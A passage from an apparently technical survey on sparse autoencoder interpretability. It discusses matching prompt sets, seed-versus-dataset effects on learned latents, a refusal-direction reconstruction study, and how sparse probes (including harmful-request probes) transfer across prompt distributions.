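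Prompts built from templates may not be comparable even when they have the same number of tokens. If the second word takes two tokens in one eight-token sentence and one token in another, the same position can hold different parts of the sentence from the third word on. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) uses pairs of sentences whose tokens line up at every word boundary, and rechecks the alignment before each causal test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies a similar rule to 32,000 prompts about subject–verb agreement. Changing the subject from singular to plural changes the correct verb, but changing a distractor noun doesn't, so the distractor change serves as a control.

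Natural text rarely allows such precision. Suvorikova and colleagues compared stories about animals with stories about families, using the first 128 tokens of each story. To count as being about a topic, a story had to include at least two words from that topic's list, such as "puppy" or "grandma", in those tokens. They dropped stories that matched both topics. This left 768 documents per topic, all from the same corpus and of the same length. The topics may still differ in other ways, such as the amount of dialogue.

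### When matching goes too far

Matching two prompt sets closely can discard most of the data. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares a language model's activations on mathematical problems and short factual questions to see whether reasoning differs internally from recall. At first, a prompt's token count was enough to predict which set it came from. Pairing each problem with a question of nearly the same length removed this shortcut but left only 20 usable examples. In a larger follow-up comparison, the sets still differed in vocabulary and subject matter.

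The 20 remaining problems are probably unusual too, because mathematical problems are usually longer than trivia questions. Whether to match on length therefore depends on the claim. A researcher making a claim about reasoning itself should control for length, but if the claim is about how latents behave on the two kinds of prompts that people actually write, length is part of the difference. Reporting the result with and without matching shows how much it depends on this choice.

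Matching prompt sets on some variables removes the difference the researcher wants to study. If family stories and animal stories had to use "mom" and "dog" equally often, little difference in topic would remain. Matching on a consequence of that difference causes the same problem. For example, choosing tokens so that a latent fires equally often in both sets guarantees that the test finds no difference in how often it fires.

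One can instead leave the prompt sets as they are and measure how much of the difference between them a variable explains. Suvorikova and colleagues recomputed their comparison of topics without the tokens on their word lists, which made up 3.4 per cent of all positions. About 78 per cent of the difference remained, so most of it doesn't come from the listed words themselves. It may still come from the listed words' influence on the words around them, since the model processed the full stories with those words included.

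### Random or diverse activations

A prompt set often contains more activations than an SAE needs, and how a researcher selects from them can change the comparison. Ghosh and colleagues compared two methods, using each to select the same number of activations. Random selection picks activations regardless of their values. Farthest-point selection repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen, which covers more of the space but favours unusual activations.

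The table shows how farthest-point selection changed the length (norm) of the activations from Gemma-2-2B. The divergence measures how much the distribution of norms after selection differs from that of the full stream.

| Activations selected | Change in mean norm | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | +28.8% | 2.28 |
| 25 million | +22.7% | 1.51 |
| 50 million | +18.9% | 1.11 |

Random selection did not change the mean norm at any budget, and the divergence was at most 0.0003 bits. Farthest-point selection caused the largest shift in the smallest sample, where it could be most selective.

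SAEs trained on random samples reconstructed activations better than those trained on farthest-point samples, and did better on several tests of targeted edits. For a ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents trained on 5 million activations, the reconstruction score was 0.993 with random selection and 0.985 with farthest-point selection, compared with 0.995 for the full data. But farthest-point selection gave latents that were easier to explain in 79 per cent of comparisons.

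Random selection is the safer way to sample two prompt sets for comparison, because each sample then represents its set. If a researcher sampled one set at random and the other for diversity, the SAEs would differ even if the underlying texts were the same. Using farthest-point selection for both sets might not solve this, because it may distort one set more than the other.

### Two seeds on each prompt set

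Even perfectly matched prompt sets will give different SAEs if the seeds differ. A crossed design separates the two effects by training at least two SAEs on each set, as in the earlier comparison of retrained language models. Call the sets P and Q and the seeds 1 and 2. The four SAEs form six pairs, shown here with invented agreement scores:

| Pair | Prompt set | Seed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
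| P1 and P2 | same | different | 0.60 |
| Q1 and Q2 | same | different | 0.62 |
| P1 and Q2 | different | different | 0.44 |
| P2 and Q1 | different | different | 0.46 |
| P1 and Q1 | different | same | 0.53 |
| P2 and Q2 | different | same | 0.55 |

The prompt effect is the average agreement within the sets minus the agreement between them, using only pairs with different seeds:

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{PP} + s_{QQ}}{2} - s_{PQ} = \frac{0.60 + 0.62}{2} - 0.45 = 0.16$$

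Changing only the seed produces a shortfall of 0.39. Comparing just one SAE from each set would have given a score of about 0.45, a shortfall of 0.55, and someone who made only this comparison might have wrongly attributed all of it to the prompts.

The last two pairs don't belong in the calculation, because shared starting weights can inflate agreement. Including them would raise the average between the sets to 0.495 and reduce the apparent prompt effect to 0.115. If all four SAEs have different seeds, all four pairs between the sets are usable.

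A researcher should report the within-set score for each prompt set as well as the average. If the scores were 0.80 for P and 0.42 for Q, the average would still be 0.61 and the prompt effect 0.16, but the between-set score of 0.45 would be far below P's within-set score and slightly above Q's.

Co-activation similarity depends on the text used to measure it, so all the pairs need the same evaluation text, preferably with equal amounts from P and Q. If the text came only from P, latents that respond to material found only in Q would hardly fire. Decoder cosines don't depend on the evaluation text, so they avoid this problem, but they also can't detect any effect of running the same SAEs on new prompts.

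### Splitting one set in half

P1 and P2 were trained on the same documents, while P1 and Q2 were trained on different ones. The prompt effect of 0.16 therefore includes any effect of training on new documents of the same kind. To measure that effect, one can randomly split P's documents in half and train an SAE on each half, with different seeds.

Suppose the agreement for these SAEs is 0.57 instead of 0.60, and the agreement for Q falls by the same amount. New documents then account for 0.03 of the prompt effect, and the kind of text accounts for the other 0.13. This calculation works only if every SAE in the study is trained on the same number of tokens, so each half has to be as large as the sets in the main comparison.

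The same check works for evaluation prompts and requires no retraining. Suvorikova and colleagues took 1,536 stories that contained none of their topic words, split them at random, and compared the halves as if they were two topics. They did this 20 times and found a statistically significant difference twice. At the usual 5 per cent level, we would expect about one false alarm in 20 comparisons. If the splits were independent, two or more would occur about a quarter of the time, so the result gives no reason to distrust the method. Many more false alarms would have suggested that the test was too sensitive.

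### Rare latents

A latent that fires on one set and never on another seems to depend on the prompts, but this may only mean that the sample was too small. Suppose a latent fires on average once in 100,000 tokens. The probability that it never fires in 50,000 independent tokens is

$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{50{,}000} \approx e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$$

If we draw two such samples from the same source, the latent has a 48 per cent chance of firing in exactly one of them (2 × 0.61 × 0.39). Almost half of latents this rare would therefore appear specific to one prompt set, even though both sets come from the same source.

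The table gives the probability of silence for other rates and sample sizes:

| Average firing rate | 50,000 tokens | 300,000 tokens | 3 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 61% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 95% | 74% | 5% |

If a latent never fires in n independent tokens, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its firing rate is below 3/n. If it never fires in 50,000 such tokens, we can therefore rule out only rates above about 1 in 17,000.

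Comparing how often a latent fires on two sets takes even more data. Lim and colleagues calculated statistics only for latents that fired at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens, or about once in 13,000. At k = 64, 97 per cent of latents qualified, but at k = 256 only 21 per cent did. A latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would have fired about 13 times and been excluded. Paulo and Belrose counted firings over 10 million tokens, in which such a latent would fire about 100 times.

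Tokens in real text are not independent, which makes a latent's failure to fire even weaker evidence. A latent for a chemical name may fire ten times in one article and then not at all for hundreds of articles. If it averages one firing per 100,000 tokens, an article that activates it appears only once per million tokens. The probability that it never fires in 50,000 tokens is then about 95 per cent, compared with 61 per cent if firings were independent.

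It can help to search for documents that should contain the property, for example by keyword, and test the latent on those. The search has to use the text and not the latent's activity, because a search by activity would miss cases where the latent should have fired but didn't.

### Documents, not tokens, are the unit

Tokens from one document share a topic, an author and a style, so 100,000 tokens contain much less information than 100,000 independent observations. If documents have m tokens each and any two tokens in a document have a correlation of r on the quantity of interest, then n tokens are worth only about

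$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. The 768 documents per topic in the TinyStories experiment contain 98,304 tokens. Even with a correlation of only 0.05, these would be worth about 13,400 independent tokens, and a margin of error that ignored this would be too small by a factor of 2.7.

Suvorikova and colleagues therefore treat each document as one observation. For every document, they calculate the average energy of each latent and the average product of the firing strengths of each pair of latents. Longer documents don't count more than shorter ones. They then use a document bootstrap to estimate how much the results would change with other documents:

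1. Draw as many documents as there are in the sample, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recalculate the energies, the co-activations and the transport plan from this new sample.
3. Repeat many times and use the spread of the results to set the confidence interval.

All pairs of SAEs use the same draw of documents, because the SAEs all process the same documents and an unusual one affects all their scores together. When two topics are compared, each topic's documents are resampled separately.

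In simulations where the true answer was known, 95 per cent intervals from this method contained it 94.5 to 95.5 per cent of the time. The method failed when a rare type of document had a large effect. In one simulation, the rare type made up 0.5 per cent of the population. Of 200 samples of 64 documents each, 145 contained no documents of that type, and the intervals from all 145 missed the true answer. Coverage was 72 per cent with 256 documents per sample and 92.5 per cent with 1,024. The bootstrap only redraws documents already in the sample, so its results don't show when a type of document is missing.

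Prompts generated from the same templates and words are not independent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* builds its 32,000 prompts from only ten sentence templates, 40 subject words and 20 distractor words, so counting each prompt as an independent observation would make the results look far more precise than they are. The study selects latents with one set of templates and words and tests them with another, which at least prevents a latent from succeeding because it responds to one particular template. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* divides 280 nouns into 70 blocks that share no words, but cautions that this doesn't make the blocks independent or a random sample of English.

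Bootstrapping documents, like resampling latents, leaves out variation between seeds. In the TinyStories experiment, the average transport cost was about 0.026 higher for family stories than for animal stories. With five SAEs, the standard error was 0.0018 from the choice of documents and 0.0038 from the choice of seeds. Sampling more documents would have reduced only the error from documents. Training 20 SAEs instead of five reduced the error from seeds to 0.0013.

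## Do features survive a change of prompts?

A change of prompts can affect either the text used to train the SAE or the text on which a trained SAE is run.

### Retraining the SAE on other text

In an informal experiment on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, changing the training text reduced the number of matched latents more than changing the seed, the type of SAE or its sparsity did. The SAEs each had 12,288 latents, and a latent counted as matched if its decoder cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the other SAE exceeded a fixed threshold.

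| What differs between the two SAEs | Both trained on OpenWebText | Both trained on TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 55% | 56% |
| Type (TopK, BatchTopK or JumpReLU) | 54–60% | 43–45% |
| Sparsity (k of 16, 32 or 64) | 43–56% | 33–50% |

When one SAE was trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and the other on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories, only 15 per cent of latents had a match. Changing the seed alone therefore accounts for a loss of about 45 points, and changing the text for roughly another 40. TinyStories is an extreme case, but only 29 per cent of latents matched between SAEs trained on the Pile and RedPajama, two broad text collections. Those SAEs shared a seed, which should have made matching easier.

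Width is harder to compare with the other factors because the result depends on the direction of matching. On OpenWebText, 89 per cent of the latents in an SAE with 3,072 latents had a match in the SAE with 12,288, but only 26 per cent of the larger SAE's latents had a match in the smaller one. The second figure is bound to be low because the larger SAE has four times as many latents.

This experiment includes a seed baseline, which most comparisons of training texts lack, but each figure comes from a single pair of SAEs. Training had probably not finished, since only about 70 per cent of an SAE's latents matched between 100 million and 400 million tokens. The SAEs reconstructed one another's texts reasonably well, so a low match rate doesn't mean that they covered entirely different parts of activation space.

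### A refusal feature that one dataset lacks

The training text can also affect whether an SAE has a latent for a particular concept. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained two ReLU SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one using text from the Pile and the other using LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and the same settings, and each was trained on 400 million tokens in the model's chat format.

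| Training text | Variance explained on chats | Active latents on chats | Variance explained on the Pile | Active latents on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2% | 57 | 74.2% | 71 |
| Pile | 75.4% | 75 | 80.8% | 63 |

Each SAE reconstructs the kind of text it was trained on better and with fewer latents. On the other kind, it leaves about a third more variance unexplained than the SAE trained on that text.

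The difference was much larger for the refusal direction, which is closely tied to whether the model refuses a request. To find this direction, Kissane and colleagues took the average activation at the end of 64 harmful requests and subtracted the average at the end of 64 harmless ones. An SAE's reconstruction of it is

$$\hat r = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,(\bar z_{\mathrm{harmful}} - \bar z_{\mathrm{harmless}})$$

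where each z̄ is the average code for one group. The decoder bias cancels in the subtraction. The latents with the largest differences between the two averages contribute most to the reconstruction, so one can keep only the top few, refit their weights and measure the remaining error.

The chat SAE came closer to the refusal direction with one latent than the Pile SAE did with 32. The chat SAE's top latent fired on the formatting tokens at the end of harmful requests. The Pile SAE's top latent fired on similar tokens, but often at the end of an assistant's answer, and its second-ranked latent fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. The Pile SAE also had a latent related to harm, but it tended to fire on words such as "bomb" rather than at the end of the request. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains enough harmful text for an SAE to learn a latent for it, but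 too few harmful instructions.

With only one SAE per dataset and model, the experiment can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of the seed. Latents for rare properties are less likely to recur between seeds, so another SAE trained on the Pile might have learned a refusal latent. The chat result does have a partial replication, because a third SAE, trained on chats but using activations from the base version of Qwen, also had a latent closer to the refusal direction than any in the Pile SAE. The choice of text therefore mattered more here than whether the activations came from the chat model.

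In either case, the Pile SAE's failure doesn't show that the chat model lacks a refusal feature, because the researchers had measured the direction in the model's activations before testing whether either SAE could reconstruct it.

### Training on the model's own text

Results may depend on which outside dataset the SAE is trained on. A method called FaithfulSAE might avoid that choice by training the SAE on text that the language model generated. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared FaithfulSAE with an unchanged TopK SAE and with one retrained on the new text. The comparison used web text from after the model's training period, financial filings, and HaluEval, a set of prompts meant to provoke false statements.

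The table shows how much the model's next-token loss changed when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation. Smaller is better.

| Model and new text | Unchanged SAE | Retrained on the new text | Trained on generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, web text | 0.0185 | 0.0375 | 0.0262 |
| GPT-2 Small, filings | 0.0089 | 0.0065 | 0.0074 |
| GPT-2 Small, HaluEval | 0.0406 | 0.0300 | 0.0278 |
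| Pythia-1.4B, web text | 0.0216 | 0.0563 | 0.0307 |
| Pythia-1.4B, filings | 0.0170 | 0.0261 | 0.0205 |
| Pythia-1.4B, HaluEval | 0.0252 | 0.0209 | 0.0514 |

Training on generated text beat the unchanged SAE in two of the six settings, and retraining on the new text beat it in three, so neither is a reliable improvement. Each result is a single score with no spread over seeds, so some of the differences may come from variation between training runs. The scores also measure only reconstruction, so they don't show whether an SAE trained on generated text learns latents that recur more often.

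Generated text is also a sample. A model produces different text when prompted to write stories than when prompted to write code, so the researcher still has to choose how to generate it.

### Properties that occur together

Training an SAE on different text can produce different latents, partly because texts differ in which properties occur together. Suppose a language model represents legal subject matter as a direction u and a formal tone as a perpendicular direction v. In a corpus of court rulings, the two always occur together with equal strength, so the activations contain s(u + v). An SAE can reconstruct this exactly with two latents, each firing with strength s, or with one latent along u + v firing with strength 1.41s. The single latent is sparser, and its L1 penalty is 1.41s instead of 2s.

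If the corpus also included casual posts about the law and formal letters about other subjects, training would favor learning u and v separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

A decoder comparison could easily miss this change. The combined latent has a cosine of 0.71 with both u and v, so it just passes the usual 0.7 threshold with either. Someone matching the two SAEs might conclude that the "formal legal text" latent had recurred, although its match fires on any formal letter.

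An SAE can mix features that occur together only some of the time. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows this in a toy model with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was present in 40 per cent of examples, so two were active on average. One feature tended to appear with each of the other four, and there were no other correlations.

An SAE with an average of two active latents recovered all five features. The researchers then started an SAE at this correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average. During training, the latents for the four features other than feature 0 each picked up some of feature 0's direction. When feature 0 instead tended to be absent while the others were present, those four latents picked up some of the opposite direction.

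A simplified case shows why mixing lowers the error. Suppose the latent for feature 1 fires, feature 0 is present with probability q, and the SAE has no active latent to spare for it. If the latent for feature 1 also adds an amount a of feature 0's direction, the expected squared error from feature 0 is

$$q(1-a)^2 + (1-q)a^2$$

This is smallest at a = q. The latent therefore points along f₁ + q f₀, where f₁ and f₀ are the two features' directions, and q depends on the text. If feature 0 accompanies feature 1 in 60 per cent of cases in one corpus and 10 per cent in another, the two latents have a cosine of 0.90, which still counts as a match. But a latent can pick up many features at once. If it picks up seven features in one corpus and seven different ones in the other, each with q = 0.25, the cosine is

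$$\frac{1}{1 + 7 \times 0.25^2} \approx 0.70$$

The more precise value is 0.696, so the latents would not match at a threshold of 0.7, even though both represent feature 1 and the language model has not changed.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not train SAEs on two corpora with different correlations, so applying their result here is an inference. The mixing also disappeared in their toy models when the SAE had the right number of active latents, but they argue that most SAEs in common use have too few.

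The right k also depends on the text, because it is the average number of features present. If two SAEs use the same k, it could therefore be right for one prompt set and too low for the other. To find a suitable k, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest training SAEs at several levels of sparsity and comparing the average absolute cosine similarity between latents of the same dictionary. In their toy models, this average was lowest at the right sparsity, because latents that mix in the same features point in more similar directions.

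Retraining an SAE with other seeds might not reveal latents that mix several features, because such a latent could recur in every rerun on the same text and still change when the text does. In a larger toy model with 50 features, about 11 were active at a time. When only five latents could be active, a trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features. If the SAE is too sparse, training therefore moves it away from the correct dictionary, whatever its starting weights.

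### When latents meet combinations they were not trained on

Running an SAE on unfamiliar text, without retraining it, can show how closely its latents depend on the combinations of features in its training data. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives conditions that the latents of an optimal dictionary must satisfy on its data. One condition, which accounts for absorption, is that no latent should fire only when another is also firing, because a single latent that adds both directions could fire in place of the two and lower the sparsity penalty.

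Dorrell finds that real SAEs meet the conditions on their training data but fail them increasingly as the test data become more distant from it. The way an SAE divides activations among its latents therefore suits the combinations in its training text, but may not be sensible for other text.

### The same latents on edited prompts

When the SAE is fixed, its decoder directions don't change, so new prompts can only change when and how strongly the latents fire. For example, a latent that seemed to represent unanswerable questions might turn out to depend on the style of one dataset. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* reports that SAE features for answerability transferred inconsistently to new kinds of questions.

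Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, edited 1,000 short English prompts to measure whether latents went silent or changed in strength. They ran 27 published SAEs on eight language models, from Pythia-70M to Llama 3.1 8B. They used six kinds of edit, each with five variants in three versions, and compared the latents at the last token of the part of the prompt that stayed the same in every version.

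One of the prompts was about someone called Maya buying tickets for a jazz concert. The table gives an example of each kind of edit and the average results over all prompts and SAEs.

| Edit | Example | Active latents that fell silent | Share of active latents that were new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant context | A sentence about an office window comes first | 47% | 46% |
| Distracting context | A note to ignore comes first | 49% | 49% |
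| Instruction added | A request to restate and answer comes first | 45% | 45% |
| Format added | The label "Prompt:" comes first | 48% | 50% |
| Punctuation | An extra comma | 19% | 20% |
| Word replaced | "Olivia" instead of "Maya" | 13% | 13% |

Adding text around a prompt deactivated nearly half of the latents that had been active, although the words at the measured position stayed the same. Even changing one word elsewhere in the prompt deactivated about one in eight.

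These averages could reflect weak latents switching on and off at random, so Mei and Ma also looked for changes that repeated. For each prompt and kind of edit, they selected up to 20 latents with large changes that went in the same direction for at least four of the five variants. In all 27 SAEs, added text changed the selected latents more than local edits did. After adjusting for the SAEs' different scales, the changes from added text were about three times as large on average. Most of the total change came from latents firing less strongly.

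The changes also carried over to new versions of the edits, so much of the change is systematic. On versions that Mei and Ma had not used for selection, the selected latents changed in the expected direction 95 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for random latents from the same pool of candidates.

Attention carries information from the added text to later tokens, so the model's activation at the measured position changes. In Pythia, blocking attention to the added context reduced the response to 5.5 per cent of its original size for irrelevant context and 9.6 per cent for distracting context. The SAEs therefore did not necessarily fail to recognise half of the features after an edit. Counting active latents can't show whether the model stopped representing a property or a different latent came to represent it. It also can't show whether a latent that kept firing did so for the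 same reason.

The same SAE processed both versions of each prompt, so the seed can't explain the differences between them, and the crossed design needed for retrained SAEs is unnecessary. But Mei and Ma did not compare SAEs that differed only in their seed, so it is unknown whether a latent and its match in a rerun would respond to the edits in the same way. The practical effect may be smaller than the number of silent latents suggests. When Mei and Ma used latents to classify requests as harmful or harmless, edits changed only 4 to 10 per cent of decisions.

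### Agreement between seeds on two topics

Suvorikova and colleagues compared seeds and prompts together in their experiment with animal and family stories on TinyStories-1M. The experiment tests whether agreement between reruns depends on the text, not whether a single latent keeps firing when the prompts change.

The 0.026 difference in average transport cost between the topics is only 2.6 per cent of the cost for animal stories, but all ten pairs of the five SAEs agreed less on family stories than on animal stories. All 190 pairs of 20 SAEs did too. The 95 per cent interval for the difference, allowing for the choice of documents and seeds, was 0.022 to 0.031, so chance variation in either is unlikely to explain it.

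The cost could be higher for two reasons. Family stories might put more energy into latents that were already poorly matched, or the same latents might fire together less consistently. To separate these, Suvorikova and colleagues took the energy weights from one topic and the costs of matching from the other. Write K_uv for the average transport cost with weights from topic u and matching costs from topic v, where a stands for animals and f for family. The effect of the weights is

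$$\Delta_w = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(K_{fa} - K_{aa}) + (K_{ff} - K_{af})\bigr]$$

This averages the effect of switching the weights before and after switching the matching costs. The weights accounted for 64 per cent of the difference and the matching costs for the remaining 36 per cent. So most of the drop in agreement came from heavier use of some latents, and the rest came from latents whose firing patterns had become less alike.

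Giving every latent equal weight made the difference too small to distinguish from chance. An equally weighted score could therefore miss an effect that comes mainly from which latents are most active on the text.

Suvorikova and colleagues used half of the documents to find the ten latents, out of 320 in the five SAEs, that contributed most to the difference. On the other half, these ten produced 17 per cent of the difference. The ones for family words raised the transport cost on family stories, while those for punctuation, narrative and animals lowered it. The best partner for a latent can also depend on the topic. In 91 of 120 tests, the share of energy that the transport plan sent between chosen latents differed significantly between topics.

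The overall effect did not generalise to larger models. With ten seeds each on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and TinyStories-33M, the intervals for the difference between topics all included zero, though this doesn't rule out an effect in those models. In a smaller comparison on GPT-2 with five seeds, the matching costs lowered agreement on family stories while the weights raised it, and the two effects partly cancelled out.

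### Reconstruction on unfamiliar text

A fixed SAE may also reconstruct new text poorly because the activations vary along directions that its dictionary covers badly. Lim, Kim and colleagues describe this geometrically. They take the r directions in which activations on the new text have the most energy, and the r main directions of the SAE's dictionary. Let Π_new and Π_dec be the projections onto these two sets of directions. Their gap is

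$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_{\mathrm{new}} - \Pi_{\mathrm{dec}} \rVert_F$$

The gap Δ is zero if both sets span the same region. Projecting the new activations onto the dictionary's region instead of the best one adds an error of at least γΔ²/2, where γ is the drop in energy between the r-th direction and the next. So if γ is above zero, any mismatch increases the error. This bound applies to the best possible projection onto a region, and an SAE's reconstruction error also depends on which latents fire.

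To reduce the gap, Lim, Kim and colleagues changed only the decoder and kept the encoder fixed, so every latent fired exactly as before. They rotated the dictionary towards the new activations and then refitted its directions, using about 2,000 activations and no labels. On GPT-2, this reduced the change in loss on HaluEval from 0.0406 to 0.0017. On Pythia's web text, the change in loss barely fell, from 0.0216 to 0.0207. So on GPT-2, the firing strengths still carried most of the information needed for reconstruction, and the old decoder directions were the main problem.

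Covering the right region isn't enough to keep individual latents useful. The team tested this on GPT-2 with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. On HaluEval, rotation alone closed the gap, but removing the 32 most important latents had less effect on the model's output than before, with a score of 0.44 instead of 0.74. Refitting the directions as well raised the score to 0.96. A refitted latent still fires on the same tokens with the same strength but adds a different direction to the reconstruction, so it can count as the same latent by co-activation and a different one by decoder cosine.

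## Does a probe trained on one prompt set work on another?

Changes in firing alone don't show whether latents still contain information about the property a researcher cares about, and testing this requires labels. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a labelled property, such as whether a request is harmful, from a model's activations or an SAE's latents. Training a probe on one prompt set and scoring it unchanged on another shows how well the same probe works on both.

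### The procedure

The probe is trained on prompt set A and tested on prompt set B. Like any matched prompt sets, A and B should differ in one stated respect. Both need examples with and without the property the probe is meant to detect.

1. Split A and B into training and test examples.
2. Using only A's training examples, choose a set S of k latents and fit a probe that adds up their firing strengths with learned weights:

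$$s(h) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, z_i(h)$$

3. Freeze everything: the latents, the weights, the threshold for a positive answer and any rescaling.
4. Score the frozen probe on the test examples of A and of B.
5. Choose latents and fit a fresh probe on B's training examples, as many as were used from A, and score it on B's test examples. This score is the ceiling, an estimate of how well this kind of probe can do on B.

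This test is worth running on a probe that reads a single latent, a probe that reads a few latents, and a dense probe, which reads all d numbers of the raw activation and doesn't use the SAE.

Researchers often choose the latents whose average firing strength differs most between the two classes, as Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) points out that this rule can favour a latent that fires strongly but separates the classes badly. Correcting for each latent's typical firing strength helps mainly when k is below 32.

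Choosing latents uses the labels, so it counts as part of training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tunes its probes by five-fold cross-validation and chooses the latents again in each fold. Choosing them once on all the data would let the held-out examples influence the probe.

The SAE and dense probes should also have access to the same tokens. When both read only the last token, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of Kantamneni's datasets. The share rose to 19.6 per cent when the SAE probes could use each latent's maximum over the whole prompt, but fell to 8.7 per cent once the dense probes could also use every token.

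### Comparing the scores

Probes are usually evaluated by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random example with the property than to a random example without it, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

Here are some invented results:

| Probe | AUC on A | AUC on B | Ceiling on B | Share kept |
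|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 29% |
| 16 latents | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 70% |
| Dense | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 85% |

The share kept is the part of the above-chance performance available on B that the frozen probe achieves. For the probe with 16 latents, it is

$$\frac{0.78 - 0.5}{0.90 - 0.5} = 0.70$$

The ceiling matters because B may be harder than A. If a fresh probe on B had reached only 0.80, the frozen probe would have kept 93 per cent, and most of its drop from 0.92 would have been due to B's difficulty rather than poor transfer. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses the same kind of ratio to compare two dictionaries on the same data. The ratio can make a poor probe look good, since a latent that scores 0.60 against a ceiling of 0.60 keeps 100 per cent, so the AUCs should always appear next to it.

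A probe's accuracy can fall on a new prompt set while its AUC stays the same, because AUC depends only on how the examples rank, whereas accuracy also depends on the threshold. Suppose that on A, harmful requests score 4 on average and harmless ones score 1, and the threshold is 2.5. On B, every score is lower by 2. The ranking and the AUC are unchanged, but most harmful requests now fall below the threshold. If half the requests are harmful, accuracy drops towards 50 per cent. Accuracy can also be high when the AUC is poor. If only 5 per cent of B's requests are harmful, a probe that labels every request harmless is 95 per cent accurate, even if its AUC is only 0.5.

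Anyone who plans to use the probe as an alarm needs to know its accuracy at the frozen threshold, including how often it misses cases and raises false alarms. AUC is the better measure of whether the latents still distinguish the classes.

Single latents are also often exactly zero, which can lower their AUC. A latent that fires on 30 per cent of positive examples and on no negative ones gives no false positives, but its AUC is only 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) warns that, with image models, an SAE may give few false positives on unfamiliar images but still detect the concept poorly. B therefore needs to include positive examples as well as negative ones.

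Rescaling a single latent by a positive factor leaves its AUC unchanged, but rescaling several latents in a probe changes their relative weights and therefore the ranking. Lim and colleagues saw a similar effect in a classifier that predicts from six statistics whether a latent will recur. They fitted it on an SAE trained on 50 million tokens and applied it to one trained on 1 billion. The AUC was 0.697 when they standardized the statistics with the first SAE's means and spreads, and 0.630 with the second's. When they moved the classifier from Pythia to GPT-2, however, they needed GPT-2's means and spreads. For a probe trained on prompt set A and tested on prompt set B, using B's means and spreads requires no labels but adapts the probe to B, so a strict transfer test keeps A's.

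### Sparse probes have mostly done worse

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on Gemma-2-9B under eight shifts between training and test prompts, using a Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 latents. For three tasks, they translated the test prompts into another language. For three others, about historical figures, they changed the names or substituted cartoon characters. The last two were harder versions of standard tests of grammar and logical entailment. Sparse probes often did worse than dense logistic regression.

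Each test set had 300 examples. If half were in each class, the 95 per cent margin of error for an AUC of 0.64 would be about 0.06. The comparison also lacks an estimate of the best achievable score, so we can tell which frozen probe did better, but not how much of each drop came from harder examples.

One of the tasks was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences, with French sentences as the new set. These are five of the eight latents that the selection rule chose, with descriptions written by a language model:

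| Description of the latent | AUC, English | AUC, French |
|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Computer systems and engineering | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Indoor settings and times of day | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Laboratory materials and equipment | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Rooms or enclosed spaces | 0.69 | 0.47 |

The living-room latent is nearly perfect in English but doesn't fire on the French phrase. When the researchers tried translations into 15 languages, it responded most strongly to the English. It depends heavily on the English words, even though its description suggests a concept. The engineering latent looks like a spurious cue that happened to separate the English examples. The laboratory latent is harder to explain, because it has the highest French AUC of all eight but no obvious connection with living rooms. Either its description is wrong or the French examples contain some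 other cue, though its lead of 0.01 over the living-room latent means little with 300 examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant latents caused the poor transfer. They had OpenAI's o1 model rank the eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropped the least relevant. Going from eight latents to one raised the AUC by 0.024 on the French sentences and by 0.052 on the entailment task, but didn't help on a third task, recognizing politicians. The gains were small compared with the losses from the shift, so irrelevant latents can't be the main reason for the poor transfer.

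In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for harmful requests. They trained probes on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using 4,046 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to get around a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with different jailbreaks and harmless tasks.

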